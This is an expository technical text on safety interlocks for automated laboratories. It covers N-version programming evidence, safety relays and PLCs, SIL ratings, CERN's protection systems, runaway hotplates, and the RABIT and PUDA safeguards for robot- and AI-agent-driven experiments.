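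Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and did not discuss it with one another. After each program had passed 200 tests, the experimenters ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of another, thoroughly tested program.

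Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

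The students made similar mistakes because parts of the problem were hard. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer's precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Versions from the two universities still failed on the same inputs, and even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

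A second version still helps a great deal. The published counts imply that an average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while two versions picked at random both failed on about 13. That corresponds to a β of about 2%, which is better than most hardware, but it is also about 36 times as many joint failures as multiplying the failure rates would predict if the versions failed independently.

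Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students criticised the experiment, calling the programming process casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. Their own experiment had stricter development rules, and only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting their results. They pointed out that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults cannot show independence. They also said they could find no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. Their own programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they conceded that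 one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult inputs.

The best support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of their critics. The team tested 20 versions on 921,000 inputs for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Majority voting among three versions still reduced the failure rate, by a factor of about 18 in Knight and Leveson's experiment and about 30 in NASA's. The critics may have been right that stricter development reduces shared faults, but according to Knight and Leveson, nobody had yet tested this in a controlled experiment. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence when very high reliability is required.

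Both experiments leave out flawed requirements, which may be the most important common cause. Knight and Leveson took their specification from an earlier project and corrected its ambiguities before giving it to the students. Leveson writes that nearly all accidents involving software in real systems have come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes, and a flaw in the requirements passes into every version. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap enough to revive such experiments. Several models given one flawed specification would still have the same problem, in addition to any errors they share.

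Suppose two teams each write a program to follow the instruction "turn off the heater when the temperature reading exceeds 150 °C". Both programs could follow it correctly and still leave the heater on if the reading froze at 118 °C. A mechanical thermostat on the reactor wall is a better second channel than another program, because it responds to the heat itself and doesn't depend on the reading.

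## Relays, safety controllers and software interlocks

A mechanical thermostat is the simplest protection the example station could have. It opens a contact at a set temperature, cutting the heater's supply either directly or through a contactor. Very little can go wrong between the heat and the cut-off, but a thermostat cannot reveal faults such as a welded contact or a loose mounting.

More complicated devices can find some of their own faults and combine several signals. In exchange they have more parts, and often a program.

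### Safety relays

The door around the station's robot arm could use a safety relay, a small box containing two relays. The door operates two switches, each feeding one relay, which gives two separate channels. Power to the arm's motors passes through a contact of each relay in series, so either relay can cut it. If one switch jams or one contact welds shut, opening the door still stops the arm.

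With duplication alone, the first fault would go unnoticed, because opening the door would still stop the arm. Safety relay units use force-guided contacts to detect a weld. A rigid link joins all the contacts in a relay so that a normally open contact and a normally closed one can never both be closed. If the normally open contact that feeds the motors welds shut, the link holds the normally closed contact open, even after the coil loses power. The start circuit runs through the normally closed contacts of both relays. After a weld, the healthy relay stops the arm when the door opens, and the arm cannot start again until somebody replaces the unit.

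The same method works for the larger contactors outside the box. DigiKey's *Safety Relay or Safety PLC?* describes a safety system that reads a normally closed auxiliary contact on each motor contactor. If one contactor has welded, the machine enters a fault state and the other contactor cannot close.

This check happens only when the relays drop out. If one relay has welded and the door stays shut for a year, the second could also weld during that time. In *Personnel Interlock systems*, a talk from the German accelerator laboratory DESY, Rathjen (2025) says that electromechanical safety circuits must be tested at least monthly if they have the highest machinery rating, and yearly at the next level down. Rathjen adds that monthly tests are often impractical because somebody has to open an interlocked door between maintenance periods.

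Some electronic door switches test themselves for short circuits while the door is shut. The switch briefly turns off each of its two outputs in turn and checks the voltage on that output. If 24 volts is still present, a short circuit is feeding the line from somewhere else, and the switch turns both outputs off.

A common-cause failure can still disable both switches. Parry (1993), in *Programmable Electronic Safety Systems*, gives the example of two magnetic door switches exposed to the same stray magnetic field. Parry, who worked on the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, suggested pairing a magnetic switch with a mechanical one.

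### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, grades them by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that rarely have to act, each level covers a tenfold range of probability of failure on demand (PFD), according to the 61508 Association's slides *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
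|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to final element. A "SIL 3" label on a controller means only that the controller is suitable for use in a SIL 3 function. Suppose the station's cut-out has such a controller, with a PFD of 0.0002, but only one temperature sensor (0.004) and one contactor (0.008). The total is about 0.012, which is SIL 1, and would still be SIL 1 if the controller never failed. Testing the sensor and contactor twice as often would halve their PFDs and bring the function into SIL 2.

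The SIL bands cover random hardware failures. Because a program doesn't wear out, the standard deals with software mistakes by prescribing how people specify, write and check the program. Rathjen's slides show that at SIL 3 at least an independent department should approve the system, rather than a single independent person. A SIL certificate for software is therefore evidence of careful work rather than a measured failure rate.

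### Safety PLCs and logic cards

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads all its inputs, runs its program and sets all its outputs. Each cycle takes between a few milliseconds and a few hundred, according to *Building an Interlock* (Hakulinen, Havart and colleagues, 2015), a comparison of interlock technologies at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. An ordinary PLC can freeze with an output on, as the computer did in the second version of the X-ray cabinet. A safety PLC runs the safety program in two channels, compares the results, tests its own memory and outputs, and turns the outputs off if any check fails.

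In a large installation, a trip signal passes from the sensor to an input card, over a network to the processor, and over the network again to an output card and the contactor. If a message fails to arrive, the receiving device waits a set time before treating this as a fault, and these waits add to the total response time.

Self-tests don't find mistakes in the program. If an engineer enters a limit of 510 °C instead of 150 °C, both channels apply the same wrong limit and agree. To prevent this, people have to check the program and then make sure that nobody changes it. The programming tool calculates a signature from the safety program and its settings, and Rathjen has the tester compare the signature on the signed printout with the one on the PLC's display. If they match at the yearly test, nobody needs to review the code again, but the tester still has to check that the equipment responds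 correctly.

Those checks also make a safety PLC much less flexible than its programmability suggests. At CERN, any change to a safety system normally requires a full set of validation tests, which often take days to prepare and run. Even a security patch can put the whole system temporarily out of service.

CERN also uses electronic logic cards, which need no program. Each card contains a few simple gates, and the wiring between cards determines the logic. Hakulinen and colleagues describe one make whose gates depend on a continually changing internal signal, so that the output turns off even if three components fail at once. Most cards in the range are certified for SIL 4 systems. Changing the logic requires a soldering iron or a wire-wrapping tool, and even a small change may mean removing many connections to reach the right one.

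Also according to the CERN comparison, no system containing program code can achieve SIL 4 under the standard. This can't be true in general, because *SIL 4 Interlocking Based on COTS Hardware* (Blaauboer, 2012) describes a SIL 4 railway interlocking built entirely from commercial PLCs.

### Microcontrollers with a watchdog

Research groups often build interlocks from boards that cost less than a hundred pounds. An ordinary processor has no second channel to check it against, so designers add a watchdog, a separate timer that the program must keep resetting. If the program stops, the timer runs out and trips the interlock.

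A quantum physics group at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland, runs its interlock on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer. According to EPFL's *Hardware layout*, the program toggles one output each time it finishes checking all the inputs, about once a second. That output feeds a "heartbeat" relay. If the signal stops changing, the relay cuts power to the entire interlock, which switches off the connected lasers and power supplies. A timer relay briefly bypasses the heartbeat relay so that the computer can restart.

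The program sends the watchdog signal at the end of each checking cycle, because a background timer could keep sending it after the checks had stopped. Even then, the watchdog shows only that the program is running. If the temperature reading is stuck at 118 °C, a program that reads it every second still finishes each cycle on time, and the watchdog never trips.

The outputs are another weak point because EPFL switches its devices with solid-state relays, which often fail in the conducting state. A relay that fails this way leaves its laser on even when the interlock has no power. An upstream contactor would still be able to disconnect the laser, and a feedback contact would show if the contactor had welded shut.

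*A low-cost and reliable laser shutter interlock using a software-command interface* (2022) describes an interlock that costs about £75 and uses an ESP32 microcontroller to control a high-power laser. The laser's existing electrical interlock, in series with its power supply, stops emission immediately, but the laser has to restart and warm up after each trip. Laboratories often override interlocks to avoid such delays. The new design instead closes a shutter inside the laser head and leaves the laser running.

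The box's input is fail-safe, so a broken wire has the same effect as an open enclosure. Either one makes the microcontroller send a "close shutter" command over a serial cable. If the box loses power, a capacitor holds enough charge to send one last command. The shutter then stays closed until somebody shuts the enclosure and presses a reset button.

The output is not fail-safe, because the shutter closes only if the laser's own controller receives the microcontroller's command and acts on it. If that controller hangs with the shutter open, or the serial cable is unplugged, the beam will stay on when somebody opens the enclosure. The microcontroller monitors the shutter's status, so it could detect the failure, but the published design gives it no second way to stop the beam. The paper suggests using the same circuit on any instrument that accepts serial commands, where it would have the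 same weakness.

The laser's original interlock could provide the second way to stop the beam. The enclosure switch could start a timer relay that opens this interlock after half a second unless a position switch shows that the shutter has closed. Users would then have to wait for the laser to warm up only when the shutter had failed, and the beam would stop even if both controllers froze. Because the shutter is inside the laser head, a laboratory might have to add an external shutter with its own position switch.

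### Dividing faults between hardware and software

The HAICU experiment at TRIUMF, Canada's particle accelerator centre, has powerful water-cooled magnets. A leak can flood the area, and a blocked pipe can overheat a coil. HaicuWiki's *Interlock System* sorts these faults by how quickly they become dangerous:

- Type A faults are drastic, such as a burst pipe. Flow switches, float switches and thermal switches detect them and trip the interlock directly.
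- Type B faults are less severe and may need some simple logic, such as "more than three flowmeters read low". Small microcontrollers measure the flows and temperatures, then send a simple good-or-bad signal to the interlock.
- Type C faults are slow changes, such as a pipe gradually clogging. The experiment's data system looks for them and gently reduces the magnet current.

The interlock is a chain of relays in series. It runs no program, because the designers wanted to reduce the chance of bugs. If any input is bad, the chain breaks. A tripped output stays off until somebody presses its reset button.

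The scheme uses software for the analysis it does well, without making anyone's safety depend on that software. If the data system misses a clogging pipe, the temperature rises until a thermal switch trips. This works only if faults are classified correctly and the type A switches react before damage occurs.

Each input also has a bypass switch. On one type of input module, bypassing a sensor turns its large status light green, and only a small yellow light shows that the sensor is disconnected. Somebody who glances at the panel could mistake a bypassed sensor for a healthy one. On the other type, the large light continues to show the sensor's actual state.

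The Advanced Light Source at Berkeley Lab supplies X-rays to many experimental stations. A small change to one station's equipment protection often meant changing the main interlock program and retesting the entire system, which could take more than a month. By then, the researchers sometimes no longer needed the change, but it stayed in the program.

The laboratory is now trying small, separate PLC boxes based on a design from the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in France, which has more than 400 of them. Users connect sensors and valves to the box and set the rules on a graphical screen without writing code. One of the first boxes was ready within a few days. Splitting the system up also limits the effect of a mistake in one box to one station.

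These boxes protect equipment, such as a chamber or a set of beamline slits, so a mistake mostly leads to repair costs. Being so easy to change would be a drawback if they protected people. Berkeley Lab's software records changes and controls who can make them, but an authorised user can still enter the wrong limit. At users' request, the laboratory is also adding a small display that would let them reset or disable the interlock at the station.

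### Separate protection systems at accelerators

Large accelerators have several protection systems to prevent different kinds of accident. SLAC, the accelerator laboratory in California, has one system to keep people out of radiation areas, a second to contain the radiation, and a third to protect the equipment. Bong and Carrone describe how SLAC also isolates its general control system from the safety PLCs that protect people, so that the PLCs work even when the control system doesn't.

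CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has a similar division.

| | Access safety system | Beam interlock system | Software interlock system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly protects | People | The accelerator | The accelerator |
| Logic | Safety PLCs and a relay loop | Programmable logic chips | A Java program on a server |
| Speed | Responds in 1–2 seconds | Responds in about 20 microseconds at each controller | Checks every 2 seconds |
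| Overrides | Maintenance keys, which block the beam while in use | Half the inputs, and only with a safe beam | Many individual checks, whatever the beam |

The access safety system stops the beam if somebody enters the tunnel and keeps it off while anybody is inside. Ladzinski (2018) gives the system's response time and rates both functions at SIL 3. A response within a second or two is enough because a person needs longer than that to get from a door to the beam. A separate access control system checks badges, scans irises and operates the doors, so faults in its complicated software should not disable the safety functions.

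Keeping control and safety separate caused a timing problem in the first years of operation, according to Ladzinski, Delamare and colleagues in *Access Safety Systems*. The entrance booths have two doors, and only one should be open at a time. If the safety system acted while somebody was passing through, it could briefly register both as open. It then cancelled the record that staff had searched the area, so they had to search it again. For an older accelerator, CERN therefore planned to run control and safety as two processes on one PLC, with priority for safety. This should prevent the timing problem, but the two functions would then share a processor.

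The beam interlock system has to be much faster, because a stray LHC beam carries far more energy than it takes to damage the machine. About 20 subsystems, such as the magnets' power supplies and the beam loss monitors, each send a signal meaning "ready for beam". *The CERN Beam Interlock System* (Puccio, Castañeda Serra and colleagues, 2010) describes 17 controllers around the ring that collect these signals. If one signal disappears, the nearest controller breaks an optical loop that runs around the machine, and the break triggers magnets that send the beam into a dump. Each beam has two loops running in opposite directions, so the message always has a short way to travel.

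Each controller implements its critical logic in two complex programmable logic devices (CPLDs) instead of a processor. A CPLD is a chip whose gates an engineer connects in a chosen pattern. Signals pass directly through the gates, so no instructions can freeze and no tasks can overwrite one another's variables, as they did in the Therac-25. The engineer can still specify the wrong pattern. CERN had different engineers write the code for the two chips, but they worked from the same specification, so Knight and Leveson's warning about shared mistakes applies here too.

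Most fault detection happens outside the chips. A separate monitoring channel can test both safety channels from end to end. Before each fill of CERN's accelerator, software compares the interlock system's settings with a database. After each emergency dump, it checks that both channels responded, and in the right order. CERN would not run the beam again without that check. A laboratory that restarts after a trip without checking both channels may already be relying on only one, because the other could have failed unnoticed.

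Puccio and colleagues predicted 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ missed dumps per hour, or one in about 35,000 years of running, and 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ false dumps per hour, or one every 46 days. The designers accepted frequent false dumps to make missed ones extremely rare. The missed-dump rate comes from component failure rates in handbooks, and no test could confirm it. The system had carried out about 1,000 emergency dumps by then. If none failed, that record supports an upper limit of about 0.003 on the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

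The two chips share a circuit board. In *Design Considerations for CERN's Second-Generation Beam Interlock System*, Romera, Bolton and colleagues describe a new design that puts the chips on separate boards to make a common-cause failure less likely. In 2023, they expected its full installation to begin in 2026.

### CERN's software interlock

The LHC's beam interlock system combines yes-or-no signals, while its software interlock system can compare measurements from different parts of CERN and catch a problem before it reaches the beam. *Operational Experience with the LHC Software Interlock System* (Ponce, Wenninger and Wozniak) gives an example from 2012, when the number of protons in each bunch varied widely. A bunch with more protons than expected could damage a system that steadies the beam. No hardware interlock measured this number, but it was already available from the smaller accelerator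 that supplies the LHC. The software compared it with the settings in the LHC and blocked the injection if they didn't match.

By 2013 the program subscribed to 2,665 data sources and made about 5,500 checks. It stops the beam by withdrawing its permission from the beam interlock system, which carries out the dump. It cannot override the hardware by giving permission when another system has withheld it.

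Missing data also counts as a failed check once a time limit has passed. This rule would have dealt with the example station's frozen temperature. In 2012 the software caused 77 beam dumps, about a fifth of them because of communication problems. Sometimes the readings from the magnets' power converters stopped arriving for several minutes. Ponce and colleagues say that the program followed its rules in every case, so it did not cause false dumps through faults of its own. However, a list of dumps does not include any that the program should have triggered but missed.

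Operators can mask many of the software's checks, which makes the program treat them as passed. These masks stay in force regardless of the beam's state. In the beam interlock system, half the inputs can never be masked, and masks on the rest stop working once the beam is powerful enough to cause damage. A laboratory could similarly allow a heater cut-out to be bypassed only below 60 °C.

Ponce and colleagues concede that the software will never reach SIL 3, but one of its functions protects people. In 2009 CERN had to keep people out of parts of the tunnel while the magnets were powered, in case a large amount of helium escaped. No hardware linked the access system to the magnet power supplies, so the software provided a link to support a written procedure. The software cuts power to the magnets if the current is too high and the area is not safe.

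CERN first intended to move this logic into the access safety system. By 2013 it had decided to leave the logic in software, because the software had been so reliable, and to improve only the signal between the two systems. The decision shows how a temporary software interlock can become permanent. As with the Therac-25's hours of use, a few years without failure are good evidence that the program runs well, but they may include very few occasions when somebody was in danger. The decision may still be reasonable, because the procedure provides other protection.

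### Should personnel protection contain software?

The first argument against software is that engineers understand relays well. Parry put relays at 98% fail-safe, with known failure modes. Hakulinen and colleagues say that any competent electrician can understand and maintain a relay system from its circuit diagram. Parry counted the difficulty of changing a relay circuit as an advantage, because people often introduce errors when they make changes without proper testing. He considered designers' fears about software well founded.

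Some manufacturers make the same case today. In Industry Today's *Refineries Reconfiguring Safety Systems, Sans PLCs*, an instrument company says each layer of software brings new unknowns. It also reports a growing shift away from PLCs, but it sells hardware that replaces them, so that claim needs better evidence.

The main argument for safety PLCs is that they find hidden faults sooner. Parry noted that staff usually tested relay systems by hand, about every six months, while electronic systems could test themselves often. If automatic tests found nine in ten of the dangerous faults in the station's trip within an hour, and the yearly test by hand continued, its PFD would fall from 0.01 to about 0.001. The automatic tests would have to include the sensor and the contactor, because the processor contributes so little of the risk.

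Relay systems also become hard to manage as they grow. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, programmable controllers were to do the work of more than 2,000 relays, according to *Programmable controllers replace relays in MFTF-B personnel-safety interlocks*. A wiring mistake among that many relays could easily escape notice. Old equipment is another problem. Cyterski and Chin, in *Personnel Protection System Upgrade for the LCLS Electron Beam Linac*, call SLAC's 50-year-old relay system a substantial risk, though they mean a risk to the laboratory's ability to operate, not to its staff.

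A PLC can also report which door or switch caused a trip, which makes it easier to repair the cause instead of just pressing reset. Control Design's *What's old and what's new with machine safety?* notes that relay systems could identify the source too, but only with extra wiring that builders were tempted to leave out.

Parry objected that there was no accepted standard for judging software, but that objection has been much weaker since the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. Operating records don't settle the dispute. Ladzinski and colleagues report that the LHC's access safety system reacted correctly every time in its first three years and caused only one needless beam dump. However, they don't say how often people were in danger, and they have no comparable record for a system built only from relays.

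The case for relays is strongest in small circuits and the case for safety PLCs in large ones, and CERN's access system uses both accordingly. Safety PLCs handle its 203 doors and 82 sectors. At the outer boundary, where the logic is simple, a separate relay loop also stops the beam if somebody breaks through. The loop doesn't wait for the PLC network's time-outs, and a fault in the PLC program cannot disable it. According to *Safety norms in Personnel Protection Systems at CERN* (Hakulinen, Ninin and Hunt, 2025), the nuclear authorities required this second, different kind of protection. CERN chose the same combination when it renovated the access system of the Super Proton Synchrotron, the accelerator that feeds the LHC.

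Few laboratories need anything so large. The example station has one door and one temperature limit, which a safety relay and a thermostat can handle without any program. A safety PLC is easier to justify when several stations share doors, gas supplies and emergency stops, and someone has time to validate every change. Neither side of the dispute argues for using the orchestrator for these safety functions.

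## Where protection sits in an automated laboratory

On the example station, the command "heat to 120 °C" passes through three programs before the heater draws current. Any of them might reject the command, but they run on different computers and check different things.

Real laboratories have similar layers. *Towards a modular architecture for science factories* (Vescovi, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2023) describes the software that Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago uses to link 15 pieces of robotic apparatus. A Python program runs a workflow, a list of actions. Each instrument has its own "node", a service on an attached computer that translates an action such as "set target temperature" into instructions for it.

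### One command, layer by layer

The station's orchestrator runs on a laboratory server. It confirms that no other job is using the reactor and may compare 120 °C with the recipe's maximum.

The driver runs on a small computer beside the station. It checks that the command exists and that its value is a number in the allowed range, then translates it for the heater's control box. Both checks happen before the translation, so they cannot catch a mistake in it. Suppose the programmer thought the control box worked in Fahrenheit. The driver converts 120 °C to 248. The box works in Celsius, so it heats the reactor towards 248 °C while the orchestrator's record still shows 120 °C.

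The firmware runs on a processor inside the control box. It may reject requested temperatures above a maximum, but the manufacturer chose that maximum to suit the heater, not this reactor. It then compares the measured temperature with the requested one and switches the power through a relay or an electronic switch.

| Layer | Where it runs | What it checks | If it fails during heating | What still protects the reactor |
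|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Laboratory server | Recipe limit; whether the reactor is free | A crash leaves the reactor at its last set temperature; a wrong request goes to the driver | Driver's range check, then the cut-out |
| Driver | Small computer beside the station | Command name, type and range | A crash leaves the reactor at its last set temperature; a wrong translation can overheat it | Cut-out |
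| Firmware | Processor in the heater's control box | Request against the heater's maximum; measured temperature against the request | Heater may stay at full power | Cut-out |
| Relay or electronic switch | No computer | Nothing | Heater may stay at full power | Cut-out |
| Separate cut-out | Thermostat or its own small controller | Measured temperature against 150 °C | Nothing visible happens until a demand or a proof test | Nothing else on this station |

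The cut-out limits the reactor's temperature but not how long it stays hot. If the driver's computer crashes during a one-hour hold at 120 °C, the command to cool down never arrives, and the reactor may stay at 120 °C all weekend. Even if the solvent slowly boils away, the cut-out won't trip while the temperature remains below its limit.

Some instruments have a watchdog that responds when the computer stops sending commands. IKA, a German manufacturer of laboratory equipment, describes one in the manual for its C-MAG HS 7 control hotplate. Once a program activates the watchdog, the program must resend a command within a set time. If the computer crashes or the cable fails, the hotplate turns off its heating and stirring, or changes to preset values. The watchdog gives no protection if the program never activates it. It acts through the hotplate's own electronics, so it cannot help if the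 power switch has failed with the current on.

### Hotplates that heat while switched off

Hotplates that overheat uncontrollably have caused laboratory fires, in some cases with the heat control turned off. *Catching up with runaway hot plates* (Pickel, Mathews and Brown, 2019) explains how this happens. In many modern hotplates, the heat control sends a signal to a microprocessor, which operates a triac, an electronic switch between the mains and the heating element. Turning the control to "off" only signals the microprocessor to stop the current. Triacs are known to fail as a short circuit, and the plate then heats to its maximum temperature, whatever the control's position.

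On 2 April 2014, a fume hood at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee contained a stirring hotplate and a closed 250 mL flask of hexane. The stirrer was on, the heat was off, and nobody was in the room. The plate heated anyway, and the hexane boiled until the flask exploded. The fire destroyed the hood. Investigators first suspected a vacuum pump below the hood, but a forensic examination showed that the hotplate had started heating by itself.

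Pickel and colleagues list 13 reports of hotplate incidents from public websites. In eight, the plate heated with its control in the off position, and in two somebody had left the heater on or turned it on by mistake. They also describe a 2017 survey in which 21 of 25 respondents reported 40 events, including 13 of spontaneous heating and 19 of uncontrolled heating. People who had seen such an event were probably more likely to answer, and nobody counted the hotplates in use, so the survey does not give a failure rate. Some of the plates were less than five years old.

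A hotplate's indicator light can also be misleading. According to the University of Waterloo's *hot plate safe work practices* (2023), a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory turned a hotplate off in 2003, felt the switch click and saw the light go out, but the coils stayed on and set fire to a beaker of oil.

Penn EHRS, the University of Pennsylvania's safety office, warns of a different cause from the failed triac. It says the processor runs whenever the hotplate is plugged in, and a firmware fault can start the heater with the switch and light off. The evidence for the triac is stronger because Oak Ridge studied that failure in detail. An orchestrator's "heater off" command is unreliable in both cases, because it cannot open a shorted triac and, after a firmware fault, it depends on the processor that has already failed.

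Unplugging the hotplate cuts its power, but plugs inside sealed glove boxes are often out of reach. Pickel and colleagues recommend a socket with its own switch for new glove boxes and fume hoods. On the example station, the cut-out's contactor cuts the power when nobody is there to do it.

### Protection inside a single instrument

For unattended heating, Penn EHRS requires hotplates with independent control circuits and safety set-points, and names an IKA model as an example. The manual for a related IKA model, the RCT 5 digital, describes a safety circuit that stops the heating when the plate reaches a set limit between 50 and 370 °C. The user sets this limit with a screwdriver, so changing a recipe doesn't change it.

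The user can test this circuit in a few minutes by heating the plate above 100 °C and turning the limit down to its minimum. The display should then show error 25. The user should also measure the current or check that the plate cools, because an error code doesn't prove that the heater has lost power.

The safety limit applies to the plate, which has to be hotter than the liquid. When a contact thermometer in the liquid controls the heating, IKA suggests setting the plate to about twice the target temperature for a fast rise without much overshoot. For a liquid at 120 °C, that means a plate at 240 °C and a safety limit of at least 255 °C, because IKA requires a 15-degree margin. A plate just below 255 °C could easily heat the reactor's contents past 150 °C, so the station still needs a cut-out that measures the temperature inside the vessel.

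The hotplate also checks whether somebody has left the temperature probe out of the liquid. By default it reports an error after five minutes. If the example station's heater ran at full power from room temperature, the reactor would reach 124 °C by then and pass 150 °C after six and a half minutes. The error would come in time with the default delay, but IKA lets users extend the delay to 30 minutes. The check works only while the probe reads less than 50 °C, so it would not detect a reading frozen at 118 °C.

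One hotplate setting could defeat an external cut-out. In what IKA calls mode B, the hotplate resumes heating after a power failure if it was heating before, which is convenient for a long unattended run. But if a cut-out disconnects the mains and reconnects them when the reactor cools, the plate starts heating again by itself. The laboratory should use mode A, which leaves heating off when power returns, and a cut-out that stays tripped until somebody resets it at the station.

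Other instruments have built-in protection against their own hazards. A laboratory centrifuge normally locks its lid while the rotor spins and will not start with the lid open. An industrial robot arm usually has a safety controller that stops the motors when someone presses the emergency stop or the arm exceeds a speed or force limit. These functions can work without the orchestrator, which is a good reason to leave them connected when automating the instrument.

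### Safe alone, dangerous together

Suppose a robot arm lowers a tube into an open centrifuge. The rotor is still and the arm is moving slowly, so neither instrument trips. A second workflow then sends a "close lid" command. The lid lock has no sensor for the arm, so the lid closes on the arm. A switch wired into the lid motor's power supply could prevent this if it closed only when the arm was in its rest position.

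A pump and a stirrer can create a more serious hazard. Suppose the example station's pump adds 2 mL of reagent a minute, and each millilitre releases 2 kJ when it reacts. With the stirrer running, the reaction produces about 67 W, well below the 200 W that the reactor loses at 120 °C, so the heater uses less power.

If the stirrer stops, the reagent may collect without reacting. After 20 minutes, the vessel holds 40 mL of unreacted reagent, which can still release 80 kJ. If the stirrer restarts and the reagent reacts at once, the temperature rises by 80,000/2,000 = 40 degrees, from 120 to 160 °C. The thermal cut-out turns off the heater at 150 °C as designed, but the temperature keeps rising because the heat is coming from the reaction.

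A rotation sensor could stop the pump when the stirrer stops. If it took ten seconds to do so, only a third of a millilitre would collect in the reactor, enough to warm it by about 0.3 °C. The sensor must detect movement in the liquid, because a magnetic stirrer's motor can keep turning after the bar in the vessel has come loose.

An instrument's own protection can create a hazard. If a hotplate's watchdog responds to a lost connection by turning off both heating and stirring, a pump on another cable may keep dosing into the unstirred vessel. The watchdog's other setting, which switches to a low temperature and a moderate stirring speed, would be safer. Someone has to consider the two instruments together to notice this, and neither manual is likely to mention the other instrument.

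### RABIT

One way to prevent such combinations is to write rules that cover all the devices. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do this with the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. In a self-driving laboratory, software both chooses and runs the experiments. At the Hein Lab, Python scripts control a robot arm, a dosing device, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate. Programmers have broken the dosing device's glass door by forgetting the command to open it.

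Previously, the laboratory relied on limits in the devices' firmware and on checks that programmers added to their own scripts. RABIT puts the rules in one place. Eleven are general, such as never moving the arm into a device whose door is closed, and four are specific to the Hein Lab, such as putting only stoppered containers in the centrifuge. The program keeps a record of each device's state and handles every command as follows:

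1. It intercepts the command and checks the rules against its record.
2. If the command moves the arm, it can test the path in a simulator that represents the other devices as boxes.
3. If the command passes, it sends it to the device and works out what state should follow.
4. It asks the devices for their actual state. If this differs from the expected state, it stops the experiment and alerts the user.

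To test RABIT, a collaborator playing a naive programmer introduced 16 dangerous changes into scripts for a cheap replica of the laboratory, which had two small arms and mock-ups of the devices. The first version caught eight. It missed a collision between the arms, which came from different manufacturers. Converting their positions to shared coordinates gave an average error of 3 cm, too much to predict a collision. RABIT also ignored the length that a vial added to an arm, so the vial hit the platform. When a programmer left out the command to pick up a vial, the experiment continued without one because the gripper had no pressure sensor. RABIT also raised no alarm when one arm silently skipped a move to a position it could not reach.

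After the researchers modified RABIT, it caught 12 of the 16, including all six that could have broken expensive equipment. To prevent collisions, they let only one arm move at a time or put a virtual wall between the two arms. The simulator raised the total to 13. RABIT gave no false alarms.

The later scores come from the same bugs that guided the changes to RABIT, so the first score, one half, is probably a better estimate of the share of new mistakes it would catch. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as a detection rate for real use. Even in its best result, RABIT missed three of 16 bugs, or about one in five. Under IEC 61511, the failure rate assumed for an ordinary control system can be no lower than one in ten demands, and RABIT's test does not support even that rate.

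Without the simulator, RABIT's checks add about 0.03 seconds per command, or 1.5%. The simulator adds about 2 seconds per command, more than doubling the time. Over a workflow of 500 commands, the added time is 15 seconds without the simulator and nearly 17 minutes with it. Most of the delay comes from the simulator's graphical display, which the researchers plan to bypass. Setting up RABIT took one Hein Lab researcher about three hours, plus about four hours of debugging with the developers. One error, involving a minus sign in a position, made the check itself wrong.

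RABIT depends heavily on the software it supervises. It intercepts commands inside the Python scripts, takes the devices' connection settings from those scripts, and determines the state of the laboratory by querying the devices. A command from another program, such as the manufacturer's own software, could bypass it. If a temperature reading freezes at 118 °C, RABIT receives that same reading even when the actual temperature has changed.

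RABIT checks the devices only when a script sends a command, so it would not detect a shorted triac during a two-hour hold with no commands. An alert stops the script, but a hotplate that has already received "heat to 120 °C" may continue heating. Wattoo and colleagues mention a similar danger, an arm that stops while holding a volatile substance. RABIT does not detect people near the arm.

RABIT is still useful because it catches mistakes between devices that their built-in interlocks cannot detect, and does so before anything moves. Its user at the Hein Lab recommended it mainly for training newcomers and for testing new or changed workflows. For those uses, missing some mistakes is acceptable as long as hardware limits the harm.

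### PUDA and reviewed drivers

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which commands to run. The agent writes an experiment as a list of commands and submits it through a command-line program. A messaging system carries each command to a computer near the instrument, and that computer runs the instrument's driver.

The driver is the safety boundary. Engineers write and review it in advance. The agent can use only the commands the driver offers and cannot rewrite the driver during an experiment. Before a command reaches the hardware, PUDA checks that the command exists, that all its inputs are present, and that their types and values are allowed. These checks block an invented command, a word in place of a number, or an out-of-range temperature such as 1,200 °C.

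The checks that Ren and colleagues describe apply to single commands, so "Heat to 120 °C" passes them all whether the reactor is full or empty and whether or not the stirrer is running. Each PUDA command controls one action on one device, which makes failures easy to trace, but a rule such as "do not dose unless the stirrer is turning" would have to go into the driver or another safeguard.

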